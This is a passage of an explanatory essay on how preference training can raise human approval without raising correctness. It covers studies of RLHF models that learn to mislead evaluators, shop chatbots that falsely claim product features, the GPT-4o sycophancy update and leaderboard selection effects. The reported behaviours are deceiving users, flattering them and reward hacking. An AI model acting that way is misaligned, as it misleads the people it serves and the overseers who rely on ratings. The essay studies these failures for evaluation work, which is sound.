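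In programming, wrong programs from the SFT model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the evaluator's three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests. In one case, the evaluator noticed that the SFT model's program was wrong but missed that the trained model's was too, although the SFT model's program passed 58.3% of the full test suite and the trained model's passed 26.8%.

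Training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and the evaluators wrote easy tests, so this pattern could arise without any program being tailored to its reader. Some of the rise in the false positive rate may also reflect real progress that the gold label doesn't measure. A program that fails only on very large inputs is better than one that fails every test, and its errors are harder to catch, but the gold label marks both as wrong. Wen and colleagues' published examples include both improvement and decline, with the share of tests passed rising from zero to 26.8% in one pair and falling from 58.1% to 32.6% in another. The average share of tests passed before and after training would show which is more common.

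The researchers also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a trigger. On Wen and colleagues' model, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that their model was writing the kind of code that training had rewarded, with no separate mode for misleading people.

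### What the models could not see during training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the study and first reran the original code for the general reward model. As before, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model chose one letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. The original SFT model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

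The cause was in the training code, which cut every story to its first 482 tokens during PPO. The researchers had to shorten many of the stories to fit Llama 2's 4,096-token limit, but not by nearly that much. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to settle the question. It answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. These figures are only estimates because they rely on GPT-4o's judgment, but it answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories.

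The reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the story, so they had little basis for scoring an answer except how plausible the argument sounded. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't identify it when it did.

This is also better evidence than the sample of 250 that accuracy on QuALITY really was flat, because a model that always answers B is right about half of the time, however well it argues. But it makes the result less surprising, because the model could improve little except its arguments.

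Chandna and colleagues then trained again with the general reward model, using a different set-up. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, which required replacing Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model with a much longer context. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before choosing an option, whereas in the original study it chose first and argued afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original study, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

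The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. Its code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They did not rerun the experiment, but they would be surprised if these cuts accounted for most of its effect.

Chandna and colleagues' rerun covers only one of the three settings, and no people judged the new model's answers, so it can't show whether wrong answers became more or less convincing. It also changed several things at once. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy fell back to roughly chance, so access to the story clearly mattered a great deal. But accuracy did not decline as the reward rose,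 so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking.

That last result counts against the researchers' own summary, which attributes the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. If that were the only cause, the hacking should have come back when the text was missing again. The newer model or the new prompts must have helped to prevent it, but the researchers did not test the two changes separately. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It leaves out cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays at chance, which are still gains in score without gains in correctness. Since accuracy fell by only about two points in the original run, the run with shortened stories is just as worrying for anyone trying to tell real gains from apparent ones.

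### The reply, and what survives

An online version of Chandna and colleagues' article includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who did the original research. They say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. People with little time can't check a long document against every answer, so a reward model that doesn't see the document imitates hurried raters. They add that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford reinforcement learning on long texts. They say they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving, and they stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

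The comparison with hurried raters is partly reasonable, since many real labellers judge summaries without reading the source. But the evaluators in this study had the passage for three minutes, long enough to look up a name or check a quotation, which a reward model without the passage cannot do. The reply also doesn't explain why the policy should lack the story. Even if a busy reader may only skim a report, its writer has normally read the documents it describes. The original paper called its pipeline standard and mentioned neither restriction.

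The faults in the code affected how the models learned to write as they did, but they don't invalidate the human evaluation. Evaluators who had the full passage, a financial incentive to be right and no knowledge of which model they were judging accepted many more wrong answers after training. This shows that a learned reward can teach a model to write wrong answers that people accept. The QuALITY experiments do not establish how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally let the model read the text it is answering questions about. The programming result is better supported, though its reward came from tests rather than people.

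A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the view that the reward caused the problem. They repeated the training with true correctness as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval and the false positive rate rose much less than in the main runs, and in one task approval fell. On the reading questions, many evaluators marked the answers as unsure because the model had not been trained to explain its answers well. These runs probably used the same shortened stories, and if so, the model could learn something useful from them when the reward depended on correctness.

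The dispute is largely about how well the judge can tell whether an answer is correct. Against a judge with $J = 0$, the policy can raise its score only by making answers more acceptable in general. Hiding the story from the reward model pushed $J$ towards zero during training, and restoring it made it possible for correctness to raise the score. But Chandna and colleagues also gave the story back to the policy, so their rerun doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better judging and how much from the policy being able to find the answer. Giving the story only to the policy in one run and only to the reward model in another would separate the two effects.

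### A shop assistant trained on first impressions

People can't judge some answers when they receive them, because the value of the answer depends on what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a simulated shop. A chatbot knows the features of three products, such as which television has 8K resolution, while the customer sees at most the price. The customer asks for advice, decides whether to buy, and rates the chatbot before finding out what the product is like.

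The researchers gave each decision a true value. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product is worth 1. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training, so the chatbot's training used no human ratings.

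As training continued, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of their decisions fell, eventually below zero, meaning that the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on these first impressions, and half used one trained on ratings that the simulated customers gave after learning how their purchase had turned out. Immediately after deciding, the two groups gave similar average satisfaction ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. The average true value of their decisions was −0.16 with the first-impressions chatbot and 0.43 with the other. After participants learned whether their product had the feature they needed, the rating fell to 2.65 for the first-impressions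 chatbot and stayed at about 3.7 for the other.

Immediate ratings from real people therefore did not distinguish a harmful adviser from a useful one. However, no group in this part of the study used the chatbot from before training, so only the simulation shows that training on first impressions made the chatbot worse.

A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined these trained chatbots' statements to customers. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. The researchers varied the information available to the chatbot about the cheapest product and recorded how often it described the product as having the feature the customer wanted. The figures are for Llama 3 8B.

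| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

These figures show how much less a customer could learn from the chatbot after training. Suppose she thinks the product is equally likely to have or lack the feature, and the chatbot has the correct information. A claim that the product has the feature should raise her confidence from 50% to 88% before training, but only to 59% after. A customer who doesn't know the claim has become less reliable will be more satisfied, because she hears good news more often.

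The chatbot had not simply become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues also asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to the feature being present. They compared $p$ with its explicit claim $y$, which is 1 if it told the customer yes and 0 if it said no, and defined an index of indifference to truth:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

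Here $r$ is the correlation between the model's claims and its probabilities. An index of 0 means that the claims follow the probabilities perfectly, and an index of 1 means they are unrelated. Systematic lying would also give an index near 0, because the claims would still follow the probabilities, but in reverse. Training raised the index by about 0.29, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.36. Part of this rise comes from the measure itself, because the claims of a model that says yes to nearly everyone vary little, which limits the correlation. But the large rise in false claims about features the chatbot knew to be missing doesn't depend on the index.

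The damage was much smaller outside the shop. *Machine Bullshit* counted four kinds of misleading language, including paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. After training, paltering became 57.8 points more common in the shop but only 7.9 points more common in a separate set of 2,400 advice scenarios. A language model made these counts, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed only slightly better than chance, so the counts are less reliable than the table of product claims. In *RLHS*, the average score on a set of tests for made-up information fell only from 0.44 to 0.43.

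The two papers share their trained models, so they are one line of evidence. This evidence is independent of Wen and colleagues' code, and the chatbot had all or most of the facts it needed, so missing information can't explain most of its false claims. But the shop is a designed test in which the customer can't check anything before giving a rating, and a language model supplied the ratings. The test shows what training on first impressions can do when $J$ is very low, but not how common such cases are in the mixed data that developers use.

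### Ratings from users: the April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues limit their doubts to ratings from annotators, whom developers hire to compare answers. They accept that training on users' ratings has already made deployed systems mislead people. The distinction matters because annotators and users can misjudge replies for different reasons. An annotator usually judges a reply to someone else's message, under written instructions, and may fail to notice that it is wrong. A user judges a reply to her own message and may like it because it praises her.

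On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it flattered them and praised whatever they proposed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, the company blamed focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, in the longer *Expanding on sycophancy*, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

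According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers told the company before the launch that the model seemed slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations showed no problem, and the new version did well in trials with a small share of users. Those trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. The company had also trained the update on such clicks, so a good result on them was weak evidence that the model had improved.

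This failure differs from the one in Wen and colleagues' experiments, where evaluators accepted wrong answers because they couldn't find the errors in time. Flattery is easy to notice, and users did notice it once they had seen enough of it. But a click records only whether someone liked one reply, and someone who likes a compliment the first time may be annoyed by the twentieth. More time or better tools for checking each reply would probably not have helped those users much.

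The episode is realistic evidence about training because it involved real users and a widely used product, which none of the experiments did, but it is also imprecise. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and listed several changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. Based on the company's account, user ratings likely contributed to the flattery, but OpenAI did not report how much.

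## How can one tell a real gain from an apparent one?

Unlike the user clicks in OpenAI's GPT-4o trials, a useful test measures something that a model can't improve just by pleasing its raters.

Suppose a developer has versions of a model from before and after preference training, and raters prefer the new one. The table lists six tests in the order it makes sense to run them.

| Test | Mistake it guards against |
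|---|---|
| Gold labels on the same questions, before and after | Thinking more answers are correct when raters only approve of more |
| Rater false positive rate on questions both models got wrong | Blaming persuasive writing when the model has only fixed its obvious errors |
| Win rate adjusted for length and style | Thinking answers are better when they are only longer or more neatly laid out |
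| Strict and lenient scoring of the same answers | Thinking the model reasons better when it only uses the expected format |
| Success in one attempt and in many | Thinking the model can solve new problems when it only solves old ones more reliably |
| Users' results and their impressions | Thinking people get more done when they only feel that they do |

### Gold labels on the same questions

Both models should answer the same questions, and which model wrote each answer should be hidden from the people or programs that assign gold labels. Using the same questions makes the test much cheaper.

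Suppose the old model is right about half the time and the developer wants to detect a gain of three points. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a gain that exists, which correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. If each model answers its own random sample of questions, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}360$$

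If both models answer the same questions and disagree on a share $d$ of them, meaning that one is right and the other wrong, the number is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times d}{0.03^2}$$

With $d = 0.10$, that is about 870 questions. Fewer questions are enough because both models are right or both are wrong on 90% of them, so luck in the choice of those questions cancels out. The models disagree on the remaining 87. If the gain is three points, the new model is right on about 57 of these and the old one on about 30. The difference of about 26 is 2.8 times its standard error of 9.3.

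Preference training can change a model a great deal, so the two models may disagree on many questions. If they disagree on 30%, the number of questions needed rises to about 2,600. A small pilot gives a rough estimate of this share, $d$. With 250 questions per model, as in Wen and colleagues' study, a comparison of two independent samples would reliably detect only gains of at least 12 or 13 points.

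These calculations cover only the chance variation from which questions are on the test. Training the same model again with a different random seed can also change its score, so a developer who wants to compare two training methods, rather than just two finished models, needs several runs of each.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

If approval has risen more than the gain in accuracy can explain, the next step is to find out which answers raters now accept, starting with the questions that both models got wrong.

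The 870 questions in the example would include about 380 that both models got wrong. That is just about enough to detect a rise in the rater false positive rate from 40% to 50%, provided a different rater judges each model's answer. Both models would answer about 400 other questions correctly. A higher acceptance rate on those would mean that correct answers had become easier to recognise.

If the gold label comes from a test suite, the developer should also compare the average share of tests that programs pass, because programs that still fail may pass more tests than before.

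### Adjusting win rates for length and style

Many prompts have no gold label, and all the developer has is the share of comparisons that the new model wins. Length and layout can raise that share, so evaluators often adjust for them with a regression. The research group behind Chatbot Arena explained its version in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

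$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_s \gamma_s z_s\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_s$ is the difference between their answers in style feature $s$, and $\gamma_s$ measures how much that feature sways voters. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. For length, the difference is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

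which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients of different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 tokens matter more between short answers. Before rescaling, the difference is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

The regression estimates strengths and style effects together from all the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, $\gamma$ for length goes up, and models that write long answers get less credit for their wins.

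For example, suppose a new model wins 60% of comparisons with the old one, a log-odds of 0.41, and its answers are longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. Subtracting the Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 leaves 0.16, or an adjusted win rate of 54%. More than half of the apparent lead would then be due to length.

Length mattered far more than layout. With all four features in the regression, the coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so lists seemed appealing mostly because answers with lists tend to be long. Adjusting for all four features left the top model in first place, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

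The regression can't adjust for features that nobody measured, such as flattery or a confident tone. The Arena's team examined one such feature, sentiment, in Chen, Chiang and colleagues' *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, after newer models began to sound more emotionally expressive.

Using regression to control for length can also remove real gains. Answers that show their working are longer and may also be right more often. Voters who reward correct answers will then appear to reward length, and the regression will lower a model's score for answers that were better as well as longer. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and proposes randomised trials as a remedy. A trial could show voters longer and shorter versions of answers with the same content.

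A single coefficient for length also assumes that length has the same effect everywhere. In August 2025, Arena's operators found that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and they went back to the unadjusted model for the search leaderboard, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. If a developer has only two models and nearly every answer from the new one is longer, there are few pairs of similar length to learn from, and the adjusted figure depends heavily on the formula.

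Even a perfect adjustment would leave a measure of approval, not of correctness.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

Adjusting for style can miss much of an apparent gain, as Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 shows. Meta entered an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. With style control switched on, it ranked fifth, as The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Chatbot Arena's operators then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model, whose answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

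Style control therefore accounted for only a small part of the gap between the two versions. Emoticons and tone may explain some of the rest, since the four style features don't include them, but the versions may also have differed in substance. The Decoder also notes that leaderboard scores are often so close that a modest drop in score can cause a large drop in rank. With gold labels for both versions' answers to the same questions, one could have measured how much of the lead was real.

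### Choosing the best of many private entries

A leaderboard can also overstate a model's quality when its developer enters many models and publishes only the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found 27 private Meta models on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release of Llama 4. A developer could see each model's score and leave the weaker models unpublished. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

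To find out how much luck could affect a score, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Their simulation suggested a bigger advantage from private testing, but they report its size inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 entries in one place and about 50 points from 20 entries in another.

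The operators of Arena, as the site is now called, disputed much of this in a reply. They point out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap and that the size of the simulated advantage depends on a spread the researchers chose. The operators' own simulation gave an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and they expect it to disappear as new votes come in. They add that any developer may test models privately.

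A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest score among 50 equally good entries will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. The 17-point gap between the identical copies could also be due to chance, because their scores had intervals of roughly ±20 points.

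However, the calculation covers only equally good entries. Developers usually test models that differ, and new votes won't remove the advantage of a model that voters really prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note in support of the operators, treats selecting such a model as a benefit, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues regard it as overfitting to the leaderboard. Which view is right depends on whether voters' preferences reflect quality. If they don't, private testing is best-of-n selection against a flawed reward, applied to whole models instead of single answers.

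The two sides also disagree about training on the site's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The operators reply that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how the model would do with the site's voters. Even so, the experiment shows that a large gain on one test may not appear on others.

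The operators have since changed some of their rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions in private, but a score based on votes collected before release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If the public version differs from the one a developer offered for early access, the operators remove the model until they can test it again.

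In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a term for each bias to its regression. In July 2026, it introduced a leaderboard that ranks models by both preference and factual accuracy, which preference votes alone can't measure even after adjustment.

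### Strict and lenient scoring

Tests with answer keys can also mislead, because a program has to find the model's answer in its reply before checking it. In April 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began to accept "The best answer is A" as a reply to multiple-choice questions. The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout's combined score rose from 36 to 43 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 49 to 50, although neither model had changed. If preference training had only taught Scout to use the expected wording, its score under the old rule would have risen by up to seven points.

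Developers can check whether a gain is real by saving the answers of the original and fine-tuned models and scoring them under both a strict rule and a lenient one. A gain that appears only under the strict rule is a gain in formatting. That may still be useful to someone whose software has to read the answers, but it isn't better reasoning. In Li's experiments, one model's strict score on maths problems rose after training while its lenient score fell. Lenient scoring also produces errors, so somebody should read a sample of the answers that the two rules score differently.

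### One attempt or many

If accuracy has risen under both rules, comparing pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@k for larger $k$ helps to tell new ability from steadier use of an old one. To estimate pass@k for a problem, a developer can run the model $n$ times, count the $c$ correct attempts, and calculate the chance that a random group of $k$ attempts includes at least one of them:

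$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@5 is 92%.

Pass@1 and pass@32 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of 80 problems on any attempt and never solves another 20. Its pass@1 is 32% and its pass@32 is practically 80%. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 problems and never solves the rest, so pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@32 falls to 50%. This training helps a user who asks once but hurts one who can run many attempts and check them all.

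Researchers disagree about what such results show. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR. The RLVR models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when given many. They concluded that RLVR had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks. It outperformed the starting model over a wide range of $k$, the number of attempts, and solved some problems that the starting model never did.

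Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. At large $k$, a model that guesses widely can therefore beat one that reasons well but repeats itself. Checking the reasoning as well as the final answer reduces this problem.

Both studies concern RLVR. For preference pairs, the nearest equivalent is the Olmo 3 comparison, which stopped at 32 attempts.

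### What users achieve and what they think they achieve

A model can pass all of these tests and still not help the people who use it. The direct check is to randomly assign people to the old or the new model, give them real tasks, and measure how long they take and how many mistakes they make. Asking them afterwards how well it went, and comparing their answers with the measurements, shows whether their impressions are a good substitute.

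In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) had programmers solve coding tasks with help from different language models. Programmers were more productive with models that had better benchmark scores, but their preferences among the assistants did not track their own performance.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found an even clearer mismatch in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks from 16 developers' own projects. The developers took 19% longer with the tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools are now old. The trial also compared having an assistant with having none, so it doesn't measure the effect of preference training. But it shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saved them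 time, even in work they know well. The customers in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop made a similar mistake when they rated a harmful adviser as highly as a useful one.

Behaviour outside the laboratory is another possible standard. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to about 26,000 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the answers to each question by votes, divided them into four levels of engagement, and asked language models to write an answer for each level. They use "AI preference" to mean whatever the models changed when aiming for a higher level, so it differs from a human rating.

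The models added claims, evidence and explicit reasoning. On the real sites, votes were more closely associated with emotional appeal and memorable wording, and had a weak negative association with reasoning. Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on the models' answers. Its rankings of other model-written answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the target level, but on real answers the correlation was −0.07. Language models acting as judges also ranked the real answers poorly, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

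People's stated choices gave a different result again. When 100 annotators compared the models' unedited answers with real ones, they picked the model's answer 60% of the time as the one they would rather like or endorse. The annotators may have valued thoroughness more than the sites' voters do, but no one on the sites had voted on the models' answers, so the two measures covered different texts.

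Zhang and colleagues also built a method that rewrites over-explained passages. It reduced their measure of the gap between models' answers and real ones by 54%. Annotators chose the edited answers 67% of the time, but the interval for that figure overlaps the one for the unedited answers. The method therefore greatly improved a constructed measure, but its improvement in people's choices was small and uncertain.

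This is good evidence against using a language model's idea of an engaging answer to predict what people will engage with. It isn't evidence about correctness, because a popular answer can be wrong. Votes also depend on when somebody posted an answer and who saw it.

Behavioural measures need testing as well. Arena now ranks agents partly by whether users mark a task as a success and whether they praise the result or complain about it. Another of its measures originally counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and an agent that made none got no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the measure to cover every turn it could judge, so that an agent also gets credit when the user has nothing to correct.

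## When should human ratings be the training signal?

Human ratings make a good training signal when raters can usually tell a better answer from a worse one and their mistakes don't all favor the same kind of answer. How often both conditions hold depends on the task.

| Situation | Example | What to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Taste is the standard | Which of two jokes is funnier | Choices made by the audience the answer is for |
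| An automatic check exists | Whether a program returns the right output | The check, plus people's choices among answers that pass it |
| People can judge with help | Whether a summary leaves out an important finding | Ratings made with critiques, better evidence or knowledge of the outcome |
| Nobody can judge in the time available | Whether a ten-year research plan is sound | No well-tested signal exists |

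### When taste is the standard

If an informed and unhurried audience prefers one joke to another, it can't be wrong about which is better, so its choices are the natural training signal. A cheaper alternative is to write down what the audience likes and have a program or a language model check outputs against that description. This works only to the extent that people can put their taste into words.

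Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how far that is. They hired no raters to supply the preferences. They collected 317 million judgements that people had already made of 2.8 million texts, including upvotes on jokes, editors' choices of stories and decisions to accept code into a project. The texts come from seven fields: maths, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. For each of 42 tasks, the researchers built three predictors of which texts people had favoured:

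- programs alone, which can count words or run tests
- programs together with written criteria that a language model applies, such as "every inference is warranted"
- a model with 8 billion parameters trained on the texts and judgements themselves, with the criteria scores as extra input.

They scored each predictor by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture is then

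$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

In predicting upvotes for stories on a Reddit writing forum, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The criteria therefore captured 57% of what the full model could predict.

The researchers may have missed some good criteria. They searched in rounds with four automatic methods and estimated how much further searching would add. If the last round raised the AUC by $G$, and a share $\mu$ of the criteria it proposed were new, the estimated gain from all later rounds is $G\mu/(1-\mu)$. This is the sum of a series in which each round adds a share $\mu$ of what the previous one added. With a last gain of 0.004 and 20% new proposals, further searching would add 0.001. The estimate assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so it could be too low if they missed a rare but important one.

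The gap can also look too large, because the full model may learn things unrelated to quality, such as signs of when somebody posted a story. As Spangher and colleagues corrected for more features of this kind, the full model's score on the Reddit stories fell by about 0.05, approaching 0.73. If the full model scored 0.73 and the criteria reached their own estimated limit of 0.668, the share the criteria miss would be 27%, not 43%, so the gap's existence is better established than its size.

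Some matters of taste are fairly easy to put into words. For joke upvotes, written criteria captured about 85% of predictable preference, and "misdirection" was among the strongest criteria. The gap between the full model and the written criteria was largest for fiction and academic peer review. Two annotators read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did, and they often found these texts unusually clear, surprising or new. They could spot these qualities but found them hard to define.

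The gap also depended on who was judging. Criteria were best at predicting the choices of expert juries and editors, and worst at predicting votes by large communities. In fiction, there was no measurable gap for curated best-of lists. A developer who wants to please a prize jury may therefore need little more than a good rubric, while one writing for a large online community should train on that community's choices.

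Hired raters may not be able to supply what a rubric misses. Spangher and colleagues cite older psychological work for the view that people under observation tend to report the preferences they can explain. Asking raters to justify each choice may therefore lead them to apply criteria that a rubric could cover at lower cost. Judgements that people make outside a study avoid this problem but have others. Votes, for example, also depend on who happened to see a text.

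Training experiments have not yet settled how much the unstated part matters. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 base models on 10,000 open-ended prompts with several rewards. One came from a reward model trained on preferences, and another from GPT-4o-mini applying a checklist. Their own reward was the average of a keyword score and a layout score. A language model had extracted the keywords from good reference answers and written small programs to check length and layout.

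| Training | 3B model, average of five tests | 7B model, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 reference answers | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT on 100,000 reference answers | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Preference reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| Model with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| Keywords and layout | 31.1 | 39.8 |

The checklist did about as well as learned preferences. However, language models judge at least three of the five tests, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers, so keyword matching may partly reward writing that such judges score highly. These tests can't detect a loss of qualities that only human readers notice. Jiang and colleagues call their method's advantage over SFT with ten times the data substantial, but it is 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger.

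Spangher and colleagues looked for such a loss by ranking the same pool of answers, most of them written by language models, with both the criteria and the full model. On average, the full model's top answer fell at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top answer fell at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. In one case, a story that was half dialogue, with a strong build-up and payoff, ranked higher under the criteria, while a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice ranked higher under the full model. Selecting by criteria seems to lose some of what the full model measures, but the difference is modest, no people judged these answers, and the researchers did not train a policy on either signal.

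### When an automatic check exists

The case for human ratings of correctness is weak when a problem has a checkable answer. Unlike human raters, a test suite isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. Developers have moved towards automatic checks. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from InstructGPT's single pipeline, which centred on human comparisons, to DeepSeek R1, which relied mostly on large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

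In several recipes from 2026, the developer first trains separate teacher models for areas such as maths, coding and agent tasks, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers to prompts, and training reduces the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of the relevant teacher at every token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. The student gets a correction for every token, whereas a preference pair records one choice between two whole answers. The student is also corrected on its own mistakes, which wouldn't happen if it only imitated the teachers' text.

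Lambert and Timbers call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They trace it to MiMo Flash V2, a model from January 2026 with about six teachers. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra later used more than ten. Developers adopted it partly because training on maths, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one at the expense of another. Not every developer has done so, and GLM-5 went through reasoning, agent and general reinforcement learning one after another.

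Public accounts of these recipes give little detail on how human preference data is still used. Older recipes mostly used it for qualities that can't be checked against an answer key. Llama 2 had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and Llama 3 used a reward model to filter answers before SFT and DPO. DeepSeek reports that the reward models in R1's last stage covered general helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of the specialist teachers may also still use preference training. But a preference stage doesn't necessarily involve human labels. Olmo 3, for example, used pairs labelled by rules and by models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much human judgement goes into most current models.

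**What tests miss in code.** A program can pass its tests even if nobody would want to maintain it. The most direct evidence is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). PRs (pull requests) are proposed changes to a code base, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real issues from open-source projects, each with tests. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, paid four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 patches by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

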